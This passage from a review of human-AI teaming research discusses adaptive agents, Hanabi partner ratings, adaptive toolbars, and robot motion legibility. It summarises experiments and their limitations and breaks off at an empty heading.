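In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did remove part of an agent and test the result with people. (They are a different team from the one that developed CECP.) Their agent, Co-π-tree, is a short program that a language model writes and then revises based on how well it plays Overcooked. One part of the program predicts what the partner is doing, and the other uses the prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if soup is ready and the partner seems to be about to deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next pot instead.

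They compared three versions:

- The full version predicts the partner's behaviour and uses the prediction.
- In the second version, the language model writes the rules for predicting the partner before it writes the rules for acting, but the agent's actions do not depend on the prediction.
- The third version has no rules for predicting the partner.

Twenty volunteers each played two games with every version they tested, one in each player's position. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, followed by the second version and then the third. Most of the full version's leads over the other versions were statistically significant.

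With simulated partners, the version without prediction came last in all ten combinations of kitchen and position, averaging 145 points. The second version averaged 155 and the full version 154. Thinking about the partner while writing the program seems to have helped the language model with these partners, but acting on the predictions added nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the partners' actions may have been too hard to predict.

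This is a more direct test than comparing unrelated agents, but the prediction it removes depends only on the partner's last completed action, what they are holding and the state of the kitchen. If a partner has just picked up an onion, the program predicts that they will put it in a pot, whoever they are and however they have played until then. The experiment therefore supports paying attention to what a person is doing now, but gives little evidence about the value of learning their habits.

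### Updating from a person's corrections

Another approach is to change the agent's policy each time the person corrects it. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated task similar to loading a dishwasher. The person chooses an object, the agent places it, and the person moves it if the agent put it in the wrong place.

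Their method, BLR-HAC, keeps a table $\theta$ with a score for every combination of object and location. A large neural network, trained on 1,000 simulated people's preferences, fills in the starting scores. The agent puts each object in the location with the highest score. If it puts object $o$ in location $r$ and the person moves it to location $c$, the update is

$$\theta_{o,r}\leftarrow\theta_{o,r}-\lambda,\qquad\theta_{o,c}\leftarrow\theta_{o,c}+\lambda$$

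where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. If the agent puts a blue bowl on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom, the bowl's score for the top shelf falls and its score for the bottom shelf rises. The update affects only that bowl, so any knowledge that people who keep blue bowls at the bottom also keep blue plates there has to come from the large network.

Before any updates to the table, the agent chose the right location 77% of the time with five objects, 67% with ten and 41% with 25. After updating the table over 20 episodes with the same simulated person, it reached about the same accuracy as a version that kept retraining the large network. With 25 objects and 25 locations, updating the table takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for retraining the network, so the agent can learn without keeping the person waiting.

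Newman and colleagues also changed the person's preferences after ten episodes. BLR-HAC's accuracy fell less than that of the other methods, but with 25 objects it recovered more slowly than the large network.

The simulated people never adapt to the agent or get better at the task, so any improvement while their preferences stay the same must come from the agent. In experiments with real people, it could also come from the person. But the simulated people correct every mistake immediately. Someone loading a real dishwasher might leave a bowl that the agent put on the wrong shelf because moving it isn't worth the trouble, and the agent would then take its mistake for the person's preference.

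*Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a way to separate the two kinds of learning with real people. Participants worked beside the same robot with its updates switched on and with them switched off. Half started with the adaptive version and half with the other, so that practice would not favour either. But without updates the robot always moved in a straight line towards its goal, and the adaptive version may have learned movements that would suit anyone better. Giving people a robot that had adapted to somebody else would control for this. If they did just as well with that robot as with one that had adapted to them, the robot would have learned about people in general.

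## Studies of predictability in card games and adaptive menus

An agent that adapts to a person may become harder for that person to predict, as Klein and co-authors argued in 2004. We can't tell from scores alone whether this happens, because people can do well with a partner they find baffling. In two groups of experiments, researchers also asked people what they thought of the system, which was a Hanabi partner in one group and office software that rearranges its menus and toolbars in the other.

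### Similar scores and different opinions

Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with two agents (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 2021). One was SmartBot, the hand-written program, which uses conventions common among human players. The other was an Other-Play agent, which had the best published cross-play scores at the time. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the order varied between people.

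After every game, players rated twelve statements on a seven-point scale, such as "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. Game scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but players favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One person scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

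Players disagreed on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to coordinate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Most of the hostility came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience highest rated the Other-Play agent lower than the other ten, usually by more than one standard deviation. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which helps little when a partner plays in an unfamiliar way.

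This is good evidence that people can dislike a partner they score well with, but weaker evidence about predictability. The study measured predictability by asking players whether the agent was reliable, and they might call an agent unreliable only because it seemed to play badly.

### Learned agents that people liked

Four of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment, described in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each of 241 people played a set of four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The analysis left out the first game with each agent. After each set, players rated eight statements, and the researchers added six of the ratings to get a teamwork rating on a scale of about 35 points. The six included "The bot is predictable" and "I understand the bot's intentions".

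Three of the agents had trained with Off-Belief Learning, which limits how much hidden meaning an agent reads into past actions. They received some of the highest ratings, above those of the rule-based agents, so people do not object to partners just because they are learned. In this larger study, SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, possibly because more of the players were beginners. Of the 241 players, 148 put their familiarity with Hanabi below the middle of the scale. Less experienced players in the 2021 study had also rated the two agents about the same.

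The results are also evidence against using cross-play scores to choose a partner for people. The Other-Play agent and a similar one called Any-Play scored best with agents of other kinds, averaging 16.4 and 16.1 points. The Off-Belief Learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8, but people gave them much better ratings. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between cross-play scores and teamwork ratings was only 0.05.

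Even the score people achieved with an agent was only weakly related to how they rated it, with a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. But the Off-Belief Learning agents also scored higher with people than the Other-Play and Any-Play agents, which may partly explain their popularity.

The researchers then looked for other features of an agent's play that went with good ratings. One was the variety of its moves, measured as the entropy

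$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the agent makes move $a$. There are 20 possible moves in the two-player game, so $H$ is 0 for an agent that always makes the same one and about 3.0 for an agent that uses them all equally. Apart from the random agent, the agents ranged from 2.56 to 2.82, and people tended to prefer those with more varied play (r = 0.30). A predictable partner is therefore not necessarily a repetitive one. Someone who hints "red" on one turn and "three" on the next may be easy to follow if each hint makes sense when it comes.

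Obvious mistakes seemed to do more harm. Players could press a button to mark a move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked an agent's decision to play a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The researchers also estimate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points if it discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often. That estimate goes beyond the data, since no agent except the random one did this more than about 0.5% of the time.

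All the correlations with features of an agent's own play are based on only seven agents, excluding the random one. There were hundreds of ratings, but each agent had a single value for entropy or cross-play. Adding one unusual agent could therefore change these correlations considerably, whatever their p-values.

### A human partner for comparison

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires about working with a partner and tested them partly with Hanabi. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a neural network called Rainbow. The rules in Piers came from human play, and Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers.

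After the two games with each partner, students rated statements about that partner on a six-point scale. The average ratings were:

| Statement | Another person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It was predictable how the partner would react in different situations** | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| **The partner could take account of information I shared** | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| **I could influence how the partner proceeded** | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
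| **Average of all the statements about cooperativity** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Students rated Piers about 1.2 standard deviations higher than Rainbow in overall cooperativity, and rated human partners only about 0.2 higher than Piers. The students learned whether each partner was human before giving their ratings, so attitudes towards machines may have affected the difference between people and Piers. Those attitudes cannot explain the difference between Piers and Rainbow, because the students knew both were artificial.

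Rainbow was a poor representative of learned agents, though. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most agents trained this way played well only with the partners they had trained with. Attig and colleagues expected people to rate Rainbow lowest, and used it to check that their questionnaires could detect a bad partner.

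None of these experiments compares an agent that learns about its partner with one that does not. SmartBot and Piers follow fixed rules. The Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning agents have a memory, but their designers did not train them to learn about individuals, and nobody tested whether they did. Any-Play trained with more varied partners, so its training gave it more incentive to tell them apart, but people rated it poorly.

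The large difference in predictability between Piers and Rainbow therefore has little to do with adapting to individuals, and probably comes from how closely each agent's play matched what people expected of a Hanabi player. The human partners were best able to learn about a student over two games, yet students found them just as predictable as Piers.

### Conflicting results with adaptive menus

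Research on office software does compare layouts that change as a person works with layouts that stay the same. Its early results seemed to contradict each other. In 2006, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, reviewed two decades of experiments, including these:

- In 1985, Greenberg and Witten reported success with a system that reorganised its menus after every change in use. It had more than a thousand entries and its users were new to it, so they had not yet learned where everything was.
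- In 1989, Mitchell and Shneiderman tested menus that put the most frequently used items first. People were slower with them, reported feeling disoriented and strongly preferred an alphabetical list that never changed.
- In 1994, Sears and Shneiderman tested *split menus*, which move a few frequently used items to a separate section at the top. People were faster and more satisfied with them.

Ten years later, Findlater and McGrenere got a different result with split menus in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*. They gave 27 people a version whose top four items changed according to what each person had used often or recently. People were significantly slower with it than with a version whose top items never changed. Most preferred a third version, in which they chose the top items themselves.

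Gajos and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the menus changed. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed once per session, or once for each person in a longer study, so people had time to learn the new layout. Findlater and McGrenere's menus could change after every selection. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied how often the menus changed while keeping everything else the same. In their own experiments, Gajos and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which buttons to promote. One rule changed the display slightly less often, but they found no difference between the two. The rules may have been too similar to show an effect.

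### Copying controls or moving them

Gajos and colleagues suspected that it also matters what happens to the layout people already know. They built three adaptive versions of the toolbars in Microsoft Word:

- *Split* copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left everything else in place.
- *Moving* took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, so the buttons around them shifted to make room.
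- *Visual Popout* left every button in place but coloured the useful ones magenta.

Twenty-six people used each version, as well as an ordinary one, for realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart. Split got significantly better ratings than the ordinary toolbars, but Moving did not. People also ranked Split first overall, even though Moving should have saved the most mouse clicks because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach.

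Completion times varied too much to be informative, because people spent most of the time thinking about the task. In a second experiment, Gajos and colleagues therefore told eight experienced users exactly which button to press. The users were faster with Split than with ordinary toolbars (p = 0.003) and perhaps slightly faster with Moving (p = 0.07).

The evidence that copying is better than moving is not clear-cut. Neither experiment found a significant difference between Split and Moving in ratings or speed. In the second experiment, many users complained that Split made them look in two places for one button, and found Moving more convenient in this respect.

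A simple calculation shows the advantage of copying. Suppose it takes 3 seconds to reach a button by the usual route and 1.5 seconds to find it on the extra toolbar, and that looking there in vain wastes half a second. If the toolbar contains the right button with probability $p$, a person who always checks it first needs, on average,

$$1.5p+3.5(1-p)$$

seconds. That is 2.5 seconds if $p$ is 50% and 2.1 seconds if it is 70%. If $p$ is only 20%, checking takes 3.1 seconds on average, but the person can ignore the toolbar and still need only 3. When software moves a button instead of copying it, the usual route may no longer work, and ignoring the change is no longer an option.

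### Varying accuracy and predictability separately

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues used the copying design to separate two properties that designers often have to trade off. *Accuracy* was how often the extra toolbar contained the button the person needed next, and was set at either 50% or 70%. A toolbar was *predictable* if it followed a rule that people could easily learn.

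The predictable toolbar always showed the eight most recently used buttons. The unpredictable one changed at random, in a sequence that the experimenters had fixed beforehand to give the intended accuracy. They used it to imitate a complex algorithm whose choices make no sense to the user. Each of 23 people worked with all four combinations, pressing 60 buttons with each. They rated the toolbars on a seven-point scale:

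| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Most recent, 50% accurate | Most recent, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to finish** | 196 s | 176 s | 199 s | 177 s |
| **Use of the toolbar when it had the right button** | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| **Behaved predictably** | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| **Felt in control** | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| **Frustrating** | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
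| **Satisfied** | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Accuracy and predictability both significantly increased satisfaction across all the ratings combined, and both made people feel more in control. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% also cut the average time by about 10% and led people to use the toolbar more often when it could help them. Predictability had no significant effect on time or toolbar use.

Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use, so they also compared the less accurate, predictable toolbar with the more accurate, random one. People knew the random toolbar was harder to predict, but they found it more useful and less frustrating, and finished sooner with it.

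One possible reason, based on the earlier calculation, is that perfect predictability would save less time than raising accuracy from 50% to 70%. If people could foresee exactly when the toolbar would help, they would avoid every wasted look and save $0.5(1-p)$ seconds per button, which is 0.25 seconds at 50% accuracy and 0.15 at 70%. The increase in accuracy saves 0.4 seconds even if people always have to check.

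Eye-tracking in a small follow-up session suggests that predictability did help people decide when to look at the toolbar. Someone who always checked it first would look there in vain 40% of the time, averaged over the two levels of accuracy. Participants looked there in vain 41% of the time with the random toolbar and 34% with the predictable one. This reduction may have been too small to affect the total time.

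Each set of 60 buttons took less than five minutes, so people had little time to build habits around the predictable toolbar. The experiment also did not measure an ordinary toolbar, so it shows that accuracy mattered more than predictability in this adaptive toolbar, but not whether either version was better than no adaptation.

### Does adapting make a system less predictable?

In the 2008 experiment, the predictable toolbar responded to the user's actions, while the random toolbar followed a sequence fixed in advance. Averaged over the two levels of accuracy, people rated the first at 4.1 for predictability and the second at 2.7. Afterwards, most of them could correctly describe the predictable toolbar's rule. The experiment therefore shows that using a person's history need not make a system hard to predict.

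Adaptation can still make an interface slower or harder to use than a layout that never changes. In the second of the 2006 experiments, people felt that the adaptive toolbars made them more efficient, but found it easier to locate buttons on the ordinary toolbar. Findlater and McGrenere's changing menus slowed people down. This disadvantage seems to depend on whether people can learn the rule behind the changes and whether they can still reach commands the old way.

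It also depends on what "adaptive" means. A system can behave differently with different people without changing for any of them:

| | Stays the same for each person | Changes while the person uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same for everyone** | An ordinary toolbar | A toolbar that follows a preset random sequence |
| **Differs between people** | A layout designed once for each person | A toolbar that shows a person's most recently used buttons |

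Only the systems in the right-hand column make a person's knowledge of the layout outdated. The predictable toolbar is in that column because of how it works, but in the experiment the researchers chose which buttons everyone had to press. The experiment therefore tested the effects of change over time and provides little evidence about the value of suiting different people.

*Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) describes SUPPLE++, a system that designs a layout once for each person. It gives each person a single test of how quickly they can carry out actions such as pointing and clicking. It uses the results to estimate how long typical tasks would take them with different layouts, and chooses the fastest. The layout then stays the same unless the person asks for a change.

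Gajos and colleagues tested it with 11 people who had motor impairments. Participants were 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with their own layouts than with the manufacturers' standard ones, and they strongly preferred their own. One participant, who controlled a trackball with his chin, closed nearly half of the speed gap between himself and participants without impairments.

Some of this gain might come from features that would help most people with motor impairments, such as larger buttons. Having participants try each other's layouts would show how much of the gain depended on individual fit. The study did not measure predictability, but a layout that never changes is predictable to its owner once they have learned it, though it could still confuse a colleague who borrows the computer.

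When an agent that shares a task with someone adapts, the change is harder to ignore than an extra toolbar. A person can ignore the toolbar and use the familiar menu, but when the robot cook adapts, its old behaviour is gone, as with the Moving toolbar. If the robot guesses wrong, it may also block the corridor, which is more disruptive than a wasted glance at a toolbar. The finding that people will accept less predictability in return for more accuracy may therefore hold only where they can safely ignore the system's mistakes.

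## Studies of legibility: whether people can read what an agent intends

Someone working beside a robot has to judge where a movement is going while it is still under way. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that the movement people expect is not always the one that best reveals the robot's goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) extended this work with methods for planning movements that reveal the goal.

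### The formal definitions

Suppose a robot's hand is following a path $\xi$ from $S$ toward a goal $G$ and has reached $Q$.

- *Predictable motion* is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The observer's inference goes from goal to path: $I_P(G)=\xi_{S\to G}$.
- *Legible motion* lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The inference goes from the first part of the path to the goal: $I_L(\xi_{S\to Q})=G$.

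To plan either kind of motion, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost $C$, for example the shortest. An observer who is trying to guess the goal considers how much closer the hand has come to each candidate:

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})\propto e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

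For example, suppose two bottles stand 15 cm apart, each 60 cm from the hand, and the cost is the length of the path in centimetres. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards the right-hand bottle, it also gets 9.6 cm closer to the other one, so the probability that the right-hand bottle is the goal rises only from 50% to 59%. If the hand instead starts at 30° to the right of the line from the hand to the midpoint between the bottles, the probability after 10 cm is 81%. The detour makes the whole path only about 1 cm longer, but someone who knew the goal would not have expected it.

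### What observers understood

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for an object. Some participants knew the goal and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they could tell the goal.

The direct paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated paths made the goal easier to identify, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct paths on a measure that rewarded early correct answers. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and each explained about 2% of the variation in the results.

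The prediction about expected paths failed for HERB, whose direct path matched people's expectations no better than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa count the result for the human reacher as a success, but print a p-value of 0.28, which may be a misprint. They then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, another to grasp the bottle from above, and another to push against the other object for support.

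In a second experiment with the dot, legibility rose as the path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot predict this because it assumes that the observer never considers goals outside the list.

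These people were only watching. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) reported in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that when people worked with a robot, legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion.

### Learning how one robot moves

A robot can use one general model of observers and make the same exaggerated movements for everyone. This suits strangers, but the answers about HERB suggest that it will suit some better than others. The robot could instead learn what a particular person expects, or the person could learn how the robot moves.

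Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested whether people get better at predicting a robot's movements after watching it move. They showed 25 people videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 situations. Before and after watching the videos, people saw three possible movements and chose the one they expected. They chose correctly 62% of the time before the videos and 77% afterwards, but did not improve when the bottle was in a place that the videos had left out.

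Other people watched HERB move less naturally, using its shoulder more and its wrist less. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, and more than doubling the number of examples did not raise it further. Which examples people see may matter more than how many. In a preliminary study, *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), people predicted movements correctly 70.2% of the time after seeing examples that held some features constant while varying others, compared with 52.4% after ordinary familiarisation.

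Dragan and Srinivasa also asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they felt was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them were too close.

In these experiments the robot did not adapt to anyone, so a newcomer could have learned the same movements from the same videos. A robot that adjusted its movements to one person's expectations might become harder for others to read. It might also need to exaggerate less with a familiar partner, just as pairs in the tangram games could shorten their descriptions. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way for designers to adjust how legible a robot's movements are, which would make it possible to reduce the exaggeration, but its experiments were simulations without human participants.

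Evidence from long partnerships is scarce. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of robots in public places look at isolated encounters or combine data from different people, and that few follow the same individuals over time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that robots that assumed people would always react the same way could influence them for a handful of interactions, but failed as people adapted. An exaggerated arm swing might likewise lose its effect on someone who has seen it many times.

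### Showing which side to pass on

In a corridor, people already know that a robot coming towards them is heading for the other end. They need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot, including these three:

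| What the robot's motion signalled | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Its destination** | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| **A passing side chosen at random beforehand** | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| **The side the person seemed less likely to take** | 5.7 | 2.3 |

The second and third versions used the same kind of signal, but only the third adapted it to the person's movement. People rated the third version as significantly more competent and less uncomfortable to meet, although they did not walk significantly more smoothly with it than with the second.

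These ratings may have little to do with legibility. People did not find it significantly easier to tell where the robot was heading with one version than with another, though in a corridor this may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The third version also tried to leave the person's preferred side free, which people might like even if they could not read its signal. That version responded to how the person was walking at the time, so the experiment does not show whether learning someone's usual side would help.

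### Signals that make sense to a stranger

In a card game, an agent can make its intentions clear by choosing hints that resemble what they refer to. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, studied how a neural network's design affects whether it learns to do this. (They are a different team from the one that developed PACE.)

In their game, two players each hold five cards, and both can see all ten. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One player, the hinter, knows which of the other player's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The other player then guesses the target.

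If the target is 2B and the hinter has a 2B, showing that card is the obvious hint. Other hints require more reasoning. In a smaller version of the game, the hinter might hold 1B and 3C, and the guesser 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, the target is probably 2A, even though the two cards have nothing in common, because a hinter who meant 1B would have shown their own 1B.

An ordinary network receives descriptions of the cards, but its possible actions are just numbered outputs, so nothing in its design connects "action 3" with showing a 2B. Ma and colleagues' network also receives a description of the action it is evaluating. It uses *attention*, a mechanism for relating inputs to each other, to compare the action with the cards and estimate how good the action would be.

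Both kinds of network trained by self-play. In cross-play, the ordinary networks won 27% of games, about the same as random guessing. The alternative networks averaged 37%, but they fell into two groups. Agents in one group matched similar cards and won 77% of their games with each other, while agents in the other matched dissimilar cards and won 71%. Pairs with one agent from each group almost always lost.

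Ma and colleagues then asked ten students to give hints in 150 games. Other students guessed the target 75% of the time, and agents from the group that matched similar cards guessed it 77% of the time. The ordinary networks did barely better than chance.

These agents had learned without data from people, but the researchers still had to choose the group whose convention people would find natural. In the games with agents, the students gave all the hints, so the experiment shows that the agents could interpret people's signals but does not directly test whether people could interpret the agents' signals.

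### Failing on purpose to reveal a limit

A person can know exactly what a robot is trying to do and still not know that it will fail without help. In their 2017 experiment on clearing a table, Nikolaidis and colleagues studied when a robot should reveal such limits. The robot could pick up bottles while the person put cups in a blue bin. It might knock the bin off the table when reaching for the nearest bottle, and it could not lift the farthest bottle unless someone emptied it first. People knew neither of these things at the start. The number of objects cleared in a round depended on what both did:

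| | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot takes the nearest bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot tries to take both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot assumed that after seeing it fail, a person had a 90% chance of knowing how to help the next time it tried the same thing. Over three rounds, trying for both bottles every time should clear about 7.6 objects (0 + 3.6 + 3.96), compared with about 6.8 for taking only the nearest bottle and 6 for doing nothing. Over two rounds, the totals are 3.6, 3.8 and 4 respectively, so failing on purpose would not be worthwhile.

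Nikolaidis and colleagues divided 60 people into four groups. For two groups, the robot planned as if people would learn only about the action they had just seen. For the other two, it planned as if people would learn about all of its limits from one surprise, so it started with the nearest bottle and tried for both in the second round. In one group from each pair, the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time, and told the robot whether they had learned.

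Teams with the first kind of robot cleared 42% more objects when the experimenter did not ask questions, and 52% more when the experimenter did. The second kind of robot acted as if people would do more than they did. In the group without questions, six of the ten people whose behaviour the paper describes did not empty the bottle in the second round, because the robot had not yet shown them that the bottle was too heavy.

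This result supports having a good general model of how people learn. In the group without questions, the more successful robot tried for both bottles in every round, so it did not need to adapt to the individual.

It is harder to tell how much people learned from the failure itself, because the experimenter also told them that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explained torque. The robot might have avoided wasting the first round by asking people at the start to empty the bottle, but none of the four groups tested this.

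### Revealing beliefs and changes

An adaptive agent acts on its inferences about its partner, so the partner needs a way to notice when those inferences are wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that a person steers with a controller. The robot infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it. If two objects are close together, efficient help looks the same for both, so the person cannot tell which one the robot has inferred.

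Their robot therefore prefers movements that someone heading for the inferred object $\theta^*$ would be much more likely to make than someone heading for any other object:

$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\log\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the robot's model of how people steer. If a movement has a probability of 0.4 for someone who wants the tissue and 0.1 for someone who wants the cup, its score is about 1.4. If both probabilities are equal, the score is 0. The robot balances this score against progress towards the object.

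In a simulation, 20 people were asked halfway through each trial which object the robot had inferred. They answered correctly 54% of the time with efficient help, little better than chance, and 96% and 99% of the time with two levels of legible help. Some preferred the weaker level because the stronger one felt too assertive. When 15 people used a real robot arm, legible help reduced their steering effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer.

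Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that a robot can reveal its current belief about a person without a screen or a spoken explanation. They did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to notice, but their robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

Revealing a belief about the current goal does not tell a person that the agent has changed its general approach. If the robot cook swings wide to the left, its partner can see which way it is going on this lap, but not whether it will go the same way on the next. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) lists other ways to show what a robot is about to do, including lights, displays and augmented-reality overlays. Liu and colleagues note that visual interfaces convey information well but need extra equipment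 and divide the user's attention. People can inspect the rules of the policy-tree agent described earlier, but few could read them in the middle of a game.

None of these experiments compared an adaptive agent that announced its changes with one that didn't. The main argument for announcing them is that people may move closer to a robot once they think they know it. Someone who has learned HERB's usual reach and moved closer to its arm is in more danger from an unannounced change than a stranger who has kept their distance.

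## How designers choose between fixed, adaptive and user-set behaviour

Designers have to decide which of a system's behaviours should adapt and who should control the changes.

### What to learn about a person

*The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) divides adaptation into two steps. In the *learning process*, the AI estimates a feature of the person, such as their goals, tiredness or knowledge. In the *influence process*, it decides how to act on that estimate. Designers of such a system assume that people differ in this feature and that responding to it will improve an outcome the designers care about, such as the team's score or the person's trust.

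Zhao and colleagues treat a feature of a person as one part of how that person makes decisions. Goals determine which results someone wants, tiredness limits what they can do, and knowledge affects what they believe about the situation. Designers can then work out in advance how a change in the feature would affect the person's behaviour. If it would have no effect, the AI doesn't need to learn it.

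Their own experiment shows that an adaptation can sound sensible and still not help. In it, 108 people played a simple rescue game in which an AI guided them to victims in a damaged office building. Players had one or three minutes to memorise the map, then four minutes to save as many victims as they could. The guide could give three levels of instruction. The most abstract, such as "Go to Office A", only helped players who remembered the map. The simplest, such as "Walk 4 steps forward", required no knowledge of it.

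An adaptive guide estimated the probability that the player was heading for the right victim. It made its instructions more abstract when the probability rose above 0.8 and simpler when the probability fell below 0.3. A fixed guide kept its instructions at one level, chosen at random for each player. Everyone played one round with each guide.

Players did not save significantly more victims with the adaptive guide (p = 0.92), even though the fixed guide was a weak baseline whose instructions were often at the wrong level for the player. The adaptive guide helped some players stay interested. Among players whose fixed guide gave only the simplest instructions, those who knew the map well gained 26 points more in engagement (on a 100-point scale) from the adaptive guide than those who knew it poorly.

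The assumption that people differ seems to have been correct. Players who knew little of the map found simple instructions more engaging than abstract ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the guide may have distracted people by switching between levels of abstraction too often. Some players also found the middle level more frustrating than the most abstract one because they had to recognise and count doors.

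Another weakness of the guide's rule was that it made the next instructions harder after a success, even when the player had only followed the simplest instructions. Anyone can walk four steps forward, so success at that is no evidence that the player knows the map.

### When adapting is worth the trouble

Adapting to an individual is worthwhile only if the AI works with that person long enough to make up for the time it spends learning about them. This is usually true of a robot in a home but rarely of one in a hotel lobby. The gain from adapting also depends on how much people differ. In the ten-round game, it shrank as more people started with the same convention.

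Sometimes the person can adapt instead of the AI. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a December 2023 experiment that measured how much this helps. Each of the 1,893 participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

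People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers gave DALL-E 3 the descriptions written for DALL-E 2, the results improved by only about half as much. The other half of the gain came from people learning to write descriptions that suited the better model.

For a third group, the language model GPT-4 rewrote each description before it went to DALL-E 3, and participants were not told. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over the weaker model. Hidden help can therefore make results worse, at least when people have an exact result in mind.

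People may also have to understand a system that has adapted to someone else. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who uses the same diagnostic system at two hospitals. Each hospital updates its copy with data from its own patients, so the copies may give different diagnoses for identical symptoms. Each copy might suit its own hospital better, but the doctor can no longer assume that what they learned about one copy applies to the other.

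Finally, an adaptive policy needs a record of the person, and the most useful facts may be the most private. A robot that helps someone out of a chair works better if its record includes their bad shoulder, but this is medical information. Designers have to decide who can see it and how long the robot stores it.

### Designs between fixed and adaptive

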